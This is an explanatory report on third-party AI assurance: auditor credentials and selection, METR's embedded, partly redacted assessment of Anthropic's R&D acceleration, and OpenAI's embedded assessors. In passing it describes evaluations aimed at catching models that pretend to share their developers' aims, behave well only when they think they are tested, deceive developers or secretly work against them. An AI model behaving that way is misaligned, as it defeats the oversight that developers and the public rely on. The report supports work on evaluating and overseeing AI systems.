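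They propose software that collects what developers and evaluators have already published, puts it in a common format and shows readers what is missing, so evaluators don't have to fill in more forms. This deals with much of the cost problem and works well for technical settings, but it records little about the evaluators beyond whether the developer, an outsider or both produced the result. It can collect details of their training, selection or contract terms only after somebody publishes them.

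## How businesses choose an AI auditor

Many companies that want an AI audit use AI that another company built. An insurer may have bought a system that handles disputed claims, or a car maker may have added an assistant that helps drivers navigate, and each wants someone other than the supplier to check it. These companies will rely on the audit themselves, so they have more reason than a developer to want a thorough one, but they still struggle to find someone who can do it.

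### Finding an evaluator

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Fathom, 2026) describes this search mainly through interviews with three people: Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence; Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI; and Patrick Sullivan, who works for the compliance firm A-LIGN. All three sell evaluation or audit work, which the industry calls assurance, and Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so all four stand to gain if readers decide that the market needs more structure. Interviews with three sellers are also limited evidence about buyers, though Fathom says that companies deploying AI told it much the same in earlier interviews.

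According to Fathom, when a Fortune 100 company needs an AI evaluation, it calls one of a handful of recognised firms. But the British government has counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market alone, about 80 of which specialise in it.

A buyer who looks further will find many impressive online profiles. Brown told Fathom that these "sound amazing" but do not reveal whether the person has ever done an audit. Audit cards would help because one of their questions is whether the evaluators have tested similar systems before. A list of past audits, with the type of system and the work done on each, would be more informative than a job title, though it would not show whether those audits were any good.

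Some buyers pay for help with the search. Chowdhury said that part of her company's work is matching clients to suitable tools, because people whose day job isn't AI evaluation can't easily tell what they need. This saves clients time, but they then have to trust the matching company's judgement instead of the evaluator's.

Even a leading developer has had trouble telling evaluators apart. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at an October 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, pointed to the lack of clear frameworks showing which outside evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. A general quality mark for "AI auditors" would not solve this problem, because skill varies so much from one kind of testing to another. OpenAI's own researchers can check some of an evaluator's work, but a hospital or insurer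 usually has nobody who can.

### Each client sets its own criteria

After finding an evaluator, the client must agree with it on what to test. As Sullivan complained, "AI audit" can mean several kinds of work, so two firms bidding for the same job may be offering different services.

They must also agree on what counts as a good result. Chowdhury said she helps clients define this "a hundred percent of the time". If a car maker worries that its AI assistant will distract drivers, for example, her team has to design a test because no standard one exists. Designing tests for each client is often appropriate, since a product that is safe for adults may need different checks before teenagers use it. But it leaves other people unable to compare the results.

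Suppose two auditors examine the same hiring tool, using the same records of 100 men and 100 women, with 60 qualified applicants in each group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the tool accepts | 48 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool accepts | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| All applicants the tool accepts | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The first auditor and its client agree that the tool is fair if women's acceptance rate is at least 80% of men's. The ratio is exactly 80%, so the tool passes. The second auditor and its client agree that the tool should reject qualified men and women about equally often. It rejects 20% of the qualified men and 50% of the qualified women, so it fails. Both auditors calculated correctly, but they tested different criteria. A reader who sees only "passed" and "failed" might think one of them was incompetent or the second was more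 rigorous. Publishing the criteria would take little effort and clear this up, although readers still couldn't rank the two results.

A law can require audits without supplying the criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the method on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to audit things other than past financial results. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor needs criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim that a system is fair is too vague to audit unless fairness is defined specifically, for example as a stated limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates.

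In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) reported that the large accounting firms checked the platforms' procedures well, but had hardly any criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown's company had lobbied for the Commission to adopt ISAE 3000, which is a reason for some caution about his verdict that the framework worked. His account of where the firms had difficulty is more convincing, because it counts partly against the approach he favours.

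### What the existing credentials certify

A buyer might hope to rely on certificates instead of reputation. Several kinds exist, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

| What somebody checks | Example | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge | A certificate in AI auditing | This person met the entry rules and passed the course or exam |
| A company's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has the required procedures for managing AI |
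| A certifier's competence | Accreditation by a national body | An outside body examined the certifier and found it fit to certify such systems |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessment and record-keeping. Brown, whose firm sells a competing kind of audit, argues that a company can have excellent paperwork and still use a hiring model that produces biased results. The certifier would not catch the bias, because it barely looks at the model.

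Even as a check on procedures, the certificate may not separate good companies from mediocre ones. One auditor interviewed for the study *Going pro?* said a company could satisfy some of the criteria by doing either "the littlest amount" or "an enormous amount". For example, a risk assessment that took an afternoon could meet the same criterion as one that took three months.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers who award ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their audit teams need to know. Accreditation is the usual way for a buyer to tell whether a certifier follows the standard. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, reported in September 2025 that seven certifiers were close to completing its first round of accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work and 12 more were at an earlier stage. UKAS was assessing them under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard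 for certifiers of management systems.

As part of this, UKAS was carrying out witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, in which assessors watch a certifier at work. This is much better evidence of competence than a CV, but the work being watched is the audit of a management system. If a software supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, a buyer can reasonably believe that the supplier has proper procedures, but the certificate is no reason to believe that anyone outside the supplier has tested the software.

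### What the personal certificates require

Certificates for individuals come closer to what Brown's clients want to know. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate. Candidates must already hold ISACA's main auditing certificate or another approved qualification, and ISACA approved six more qualifications in July 2025. These entry rules give a buyer some confidence that an AAIA holder knows how to plan an audit and weigh evidence.

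The exam adds less. Candidates answer 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, according to *ISACA AAIA*, a datasheet from the cybersecurity company Check Point for a training course on the certificate. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists AI governance and risk as about a third of the exam. Questions like these can test whether a candidate knows that a model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, but not whether the candidate could find out what an unfamiliar model can do.

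The other main certificates vary in purpose. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a course and certificate in AI governance, aimed mainly at people managing AI inside companies. BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity each train auditors and certify them under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also offers training, and Brown says it is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise other providers' courses. It is unclear whether any of these requires a candidate to evaluate a working model to a standard that outsiders can check. There is also no common exam, so a buyer can't compare an auditor trained by BABL AI with one trained by ForHumanity.

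The British government reached a similar view in 2025, finding the quality of existing certificates hard to judge and noting that none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that audit firms mostly train their staff in-house because outside courses are expensive and teach few practical skills. The Audit Cards study had left open whether evaluators get much training. Many seem to get some, but only their employers can describe it. Buyers would currently learn more from an evaluator's published training syllabus, with its practical exercises, than from most certificates.

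### What practitioners want from a profession

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession, with agreed training, qualifications and rules of conduct. They work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 15 people, including auditors, model evaluators, members of standards bodies and sellers of training.

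The interviewees agreed that the field needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They mostly agreed that nobody is likely to have all three in depth, so a good audit needs a team. Certifying individuals doesn't ensure that a team covers all three, because a firm could employ five certified people who all know the law and none who can test a model. Accrediting the whole firm would address this better, provided the accreditor checked the staff's mix of skills.

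Interviewees agreed much less on what the work consists of. Some, especially those from finance, wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal check with defined roles and consequences, while others used it for almost any assessment. The necessary skills also depend on the system. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is even roughly right, a certificate earned on chatbots is weak evidence that its holder can audit an agent.

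Nearly all the interviewees liked the idea of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues warn that their interviewees' incentives may be misaligned. Among others, they thank the IAPP and the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, and all three organisations sell or award credentials. Brown, who heads BABL AI, appears in this study, in Fathom's and in his own essay, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

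The doubts about certificates are more persuasive because several came from people with something to sell. One interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that "it's hard to know which". Another said that experienced people don't need one. If they don't get certified, buyers may start to see certificates as a sign of inexperience, which would give the best evaluators even less reason to get one.

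A certificate can still be worth having if buyers accept it. An interviewee at a multinational consulting firm described asking a small supplier to get certified. The process was very demanding, but afterwards the supplier could also work with many of the consulting firm's competitors. The supplier did not have to satisfy each customer separately, but this shows only that the customers trusted the certificate, perhaps wrongly.

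Groves and colleagues made seven recommendations. The most relevant to choosing an auditor is to split certification into separate tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, so that a certificate shows what its holder can do. They also recommend a mix of general and specialised standards, public support for training, and a stronger professional culture. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who break the rules. Certificate holders have less to fear from doing poor work if they can't lose their certificates.

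### Britain's choice to start with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to raise the quality of audits: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes, such as the method an auditor uses to test for bias, and accrediting audit firms. The government decided to start with the professionals.

The government's case against the alternatives was mostly about timing. Accreditors need standards to assess firms against, and few suitable ones existed for AI. Certifying processes would be slow and expensive, and many audits combine several processes in ways that differ from client to client. The government cited research on the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. It also worried that certifying a method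 would imply a consensus that did not exist.

This last argument applies to people too, since an examiner has to decide which answers are right. The British government partly accepted this. It said that setting up a regulated professional body now might be premature, and that a group of experts should first write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills required. Certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because their work is relatively mature.

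The group took nine months to appear. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced it in June 2026, with an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, whose other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. By the end of that term, it is due to produce the skills framework, the code of ethics, a process for registering people who follow the code, and a list of the information auditors need from clients. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members have yet to consider whether the profession should use certification or registration.

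The roadmap uses "certification" for helping people develop expertise in a subject, and "registration" for assessing their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. The difference could matter to buyers. If anyone could join a register by signing the code of ethics, the register would show that its members had promised to behave well, but not that they could test a model. The promise would be of some help if a body could remove members who broke it.

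The government has also funded the science of testing, giving £10.5 million in January 2026 to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). In September the centre was still deciding what to work on first, and asked for evidence on which testing problems were most pressing. At the end of November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", with the consortium still working on the profession. Buckley works for techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group. For now, a British company looking for an AI auditor has much the same information as it had before the roadmap.

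### Whether credentials would come too early

Critics of early credentials worry that they will lock in today's weak methods. AI changes faster than people write exams and standards, and auditors who have paid to learn a method have a reason to defend it. Some interviewees in *Going pro?* feared that even short-term use of poor standards would reduce audits to box-ticking. Others thought an imperfect standard was better than none, because it gets companies used to being audited and gives people something to improve.

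Credentials could also shut out small evaluators. Suppose getting and keeping an accreditation costs $60,000 a year. A firm that does 200 audits a year would pay $300 per audit, but a specialist that does four would pay $15,000. Complex rules have a similar effect. One interviewee said that the Digital Services Act's audit requirements were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the Big Four accounting firms, which have extensive experience of auditing but not necessarily of testing algorithms.

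Supporters of credentials can answer much of this criticism by changing how the credentials are designed. Certificates could expire. Toxicologists have to recertify every five years, and AI auditors would probably need to do so much more often. Separate tracks would let a two-person firm qualify in the one kind of testing it does. Groves and colleagues suggest subsidies to encourage certification. Chowdhury favors standards that specify what an evaluation must achieve but not the exact test, which would leave evaluators free to improve their methods.

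Small and new evaluators are already shut out, however good they are, when large companies consider only the few evaluators they know. A fair and affordable credentialing exam would give them a way in. The worry that credentials would exclude small firms is therefore a better argument against expensive credentials than against credentials in general.

The worry about weak methods is harder to answer, because nobody yet knows which methods work best. A code of ethics carries little risk, since rules on conflicts of interest don't depend on the state of the science, but an exam on the correct way to test an AI agent could quickly go out of date. Proficiency tests, in which evaluators examine a system with known flaws, would partly avoid this problem because the examiner can judge what evaluators find without prescribing their methods.

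## METR at Anthropic: deep access, redacted evidence and reliance on judgement

No existing certificate covers the most sensitive work in AI evaluation, in which outsiders judge a developer's risks from evidence that normally only its own staff see. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done this kind of work at Anthropic since 2025. It now sees much more evidence and has more freedom to publish than it used to. But when METR published its deepest investigation of the company in November 2026, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

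### How METR's access grew

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, in October 2025, covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. For that review, METR received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and answers to its questions in writing and in interviews. It had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

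METR has used these reviews to disagree with Anthropic's reasoning. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests.

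METR also saw material that the public did not. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

When an evaluator reviews a developer's report, the developer has already chosen the subject and framed the argument. In early 2026 METR instead wrote its own report, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report itself.

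METR openly acknowledged that it had agreed to let any company leave unannounced until the company approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies joined such a pilot, four with good safeguards and one with poor ones. If the fifth left after reading its private report, the public report would cover only the other four, and readers would not know that a fifth had taken part. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it.

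Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although buyers and regulators would find such comparisons very useful.

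### The September pledges and the October terms

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can mean very little until someone specifies what the evaluators may see and publish.

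Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

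Some information remains off limits, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic excludes architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident. Anthropic can approve exceptions where the information matters to a risk assessment.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require deletions in categories defined in advance, such as verbatim confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether something falls into one of them. METR may publish its opinion of whether a deletion was justified and describe the access it really had. These terms are much better for METR than the ones it had been working under:

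| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, published in October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
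| Assessment of research speed, published in November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Require deletions in set categories |

Anthropic did not always use these powers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication review. They agreed that the risk was low but, as 春夏冬 recounts, attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities. They also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed from its own report. The reviewers knew about the veto while they wrote, which can affect a review even if the veto is never used, but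 it doesn't seem to have made this one especially gentle.

Anthropic does not seem to pay METR for its evaluations. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. For the embedded work, Anthropic is discussing a trial in which non-profit evaluators such as METR would use their own money.

### What METR found in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal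 data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Anthropic had a broader right to redact than those terms allow. The November redactions are therefore probably not a fair test of the new terms. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes other limits on METR's access: Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

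Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

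The assessment also showed how much a public report can leave out. In August Anthropic's public report described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, but less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Readers of the public report couldn't have known whether "less than double" meant 1.97 or 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

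A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What a reader can check

The public part of METR's case relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also published results from other ways of doing the analysis, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. On the benchmark evidence alone, the pace of Anthropic's progress might have barely increased or nearly tripled.

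METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together with the rest of the assessment, it leaves readers in roughly this position:

| Question | What a reader can see | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are benchmark scores rising? | METR's estimate, its confidence interval and the alternative results | Anthropic's scores for models it has not released |
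| How quickly are training methods improving? | That METR saw estimates of this and other key measures | The estimates and measures themselves |
| Is anything likely to slow progress down? | METR's general conclusions | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | The 80% guess and METR's warning about it | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |

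Readers know about these gaps because METR had negotiated the right to reveal them. Under its published approach to transparency, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is much better than silent redaction, since readers can at least tell which conclusions they cannot check.

Readers still have to trust METR a great deal, both to report the redacted evidence honestly and to weigh it well. METR wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, so another competent team might have weighed it differently. METR's own team was not unanimous, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

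Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other laboratories is a fairly good reason, since anyone worried about AI developing too quickly should not want every laboratory to learn what is working at the fastest ones. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

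In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) said he would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also suggested that Congress should want to see the full version, and backed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A legislature could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, but it would need staff who could interpret it.

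Many people will see only the headline figure, and METR's caveats do little for relying parties who never read them. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the figure as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### The dispute over METR's independence

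SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) points to social ties between the two organisations, METR's small staff, and access that Anthropic can revoke. METR's own disclosures support much of this criticism.

One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That seems a reasonable way to handle a known conflict, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes for a future offer and has nothing to disclose yet.

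Some of the ties are older. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. In 2022, the funder Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants for the center. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. These links are a reason for caution but not evidence that anyone softened a finding.

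The criticism about staff is partly about how much work they could do. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, or a little over half a year's work for one person, which is not much for a study of research across a whole company. The embedded team is larger, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to hire. More staff could have done more interviews and analysis, but the same material would still have been redacted.

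Revocable access is a more serious problem. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. Anthropic therefore had some control over what METR examined as well as what was published. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which limits how far a good public reputation can protect METR.

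METR's funding rules are a better defence against the charge that it works for its hosts. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free tokens to use Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR discloses that several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens are a benefit, but losing them would probably hurt METR much less than losing access.

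METR's record is also evidence of some independence. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to confirm its own view.

However, METR agreed with Anthropic in May, October and November that the overall risk was low or very low. This could mean that Anthropic was right, or that METR was willing to criticize Anthropic's arguments but reluctant to dispute its conclusions. The main November finding doesn't show which explanation is correct, because Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A much harder test would be whether METR would conclude that a model was too dangerous when Anthropic wanted to continue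 with it.

METR has been fairly modest about its role. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said METR had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. METR has also said that the 2026 pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. At both times, it would presumably have answered Gyges's question with "not yet". METR can now publicly contradict Anthropic with better evidence than other outsiders have. This makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead people, but METR has no power to make Anthropic change course.

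Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he says he doesn't mean it as a criticism. The alternatives also have drawbacks. An evaluator could use only public evidence, but METR would not have found the 1.97 that way. Or it could mark developers down for anything they withhold. Shlegeris points out that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, did this to Google on security, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

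He also says Redwood would not be in serious trouble if AI developers refused to work with it, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them. An evaluator with plenty of other work has less to lose by being blunt. METR does some work that needs no special access, but it could not do an assessment like November's without that access.

### Anthropic's criteria and the Accenture partnership

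Anthropic has published four requirements for evaluators of the most advanced models:

- Expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.
- Independence, which means holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally.
- Enough authority to make a real assessment of the risks.
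- Freedom to publish what they observe and conclude.

These requirements are sensible, but the second is stricter than it looks. METR does not depend on Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do embedded work. It is hard to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent while developers can refuse access.

The requirements can also be used to check Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they follow their developers' intentions, and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

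News outlets added the two sums, as in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The total is what the companies expect to invest, not a budget for auditing Anthropic, but it is still very large for this field. Spread evenly over five years, each company's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, so either would spend the equivalent of METR's $71 million in a little over four months.

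The partnership's expertise is difficult to judge from outside. Anthropic emphasises Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments use AI. That experience should help in finding problems that arise in offices and hospitals, but catching a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested takes a different skill. Faculty may have people who can do this. A list of the team's past evaluations would be better evidence than the parent company's size.

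Independence is the clearest weakness, because Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Anthropic would prefer the long-run funding to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet, as 春夏冬 explains. Accenture is large enough that it could presumably survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may not be strictly dependent on Anthropic financially. But the managers responsible for the partnership could have a lot to lose. Accenture also earns money by helping organisations adopt AI, and that business does better when customers trust the models.

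Accenture also has less authority and freedom to publish than METR. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it said its other partnerships were at an early stage and gave partners less information and narrower publication rights. At the lowest of its three levels of access, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish.

The partnership therefore currently falls short of Anthropic's own standard. The case for it is still decent because very few people can do this work and a large firm can train many more. Anthropic also admits that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards and no settled way to fund it. But until the funding and publication rights change, a favourable report from Accenture should probably count for less than one from METR.

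### What disclosure about the team would add

When a developer withholds the evidence, readers have to rely on what they know about the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has at least doubled, and then METR reports that it has. If the reader believes METR would report this 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 89%. A more sceptical reader who also starts at 50% might put those figures at 60% and 40%, and would end up at 60%. The two readers disagree about how reliable METR is, and information about the team could bring their estimates closer together.

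How METR and Anthropic selected the embedded team matters more than usual because METR has to keep the team's work from its other staff, including those working with Anthropic on separate projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning. METR's general reputation is therefore weaker evidence about this team's work than about an ordinary METR report. Readers would benefit from knowing who the six members are, what they have worked on, and whether Anthropic could reject any of them.

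Some of this information would be hard to interpret, because people who can make sense of confidential data on training large models have often learned to do so at an AI developer. The most skilled evaluators may therefore also have the closest ties to the industry. Disclosure would let readers weigh an evaluator's skill against those ties, but they would still have to judge which matters more.

Details of the team's training would probably add less, because no recognised course covers work this new. Evidence of how well the team performs would be more useful. For example, Anthropic could give the team internal records from an earlier period, without the later results, and check how well it estimates what happened next.

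Disclosing methods could help the most, especially if METR published them before seeing the evidence. It could state which measures it planned to use, how much weight each would get, and what results would change its mind. Even if Anthropic later redacted the measurements, readers would know which rule METR had meant to apply and could ask about any departure from it. METR could also publish each team member's separate estimate. Five estimates between 1.8 and 2.2 would suggest that the hidden evidence was fairly clear, while a spread from 1.2 to 3 would suggest that the answer depended a lot on who assessed the evidence.

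Simple facts about the process can help readers judge a review even when they can't see the material reviewed. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, readers learned that it had received 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. This suggests that the review was reasonably thorough.

But none of these disclosures would show readers that METR had misread the evidence. Someone else would have to examine it. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators to have METR's level of access and publish their own analyses. If a second team were as reliable as the first reader believes METR to be, and independently reached the same conclusion, that reader's confidence would rise from 89% to about 98%. The gain would be much smaller if the two teams had similar backgrounds and relied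 on the same Anthropic staff to explain the data, because they could easily make the same mistake.

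## OpenAI's four embedded assessors: what the contracts let them disclose

OpenAI has also started letting outsiders work inside the company, though on narrower terms than Anthropic gives METR's embedded team. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave.

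The contracts limit what the assessors can see and publish, but at least two of the four can tell the public about those limits. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment.

### Who is assessing what

The subjects are all related to whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't.

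| Assessor | General subject | Size and length | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A team of researchers who study models' internal workings | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
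| METR | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | Two assessments, one agreed only provisionally | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | The public, after redaction, and a board committee in full |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desk space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR has a general policy of refusing money from the leading AI companies. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve their models. This work may well make the models safer, but a relying party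 shouldn't treat it as the outside check that a published Apollo report would be.

### How the protocol works

The six parts of OpenAI's protocol are scoping, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, and publication. The assessors' announcements show how several of these work in practice.

Scoping means agreeing on the questions and the access needed to answer them. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access it has agreed on with OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

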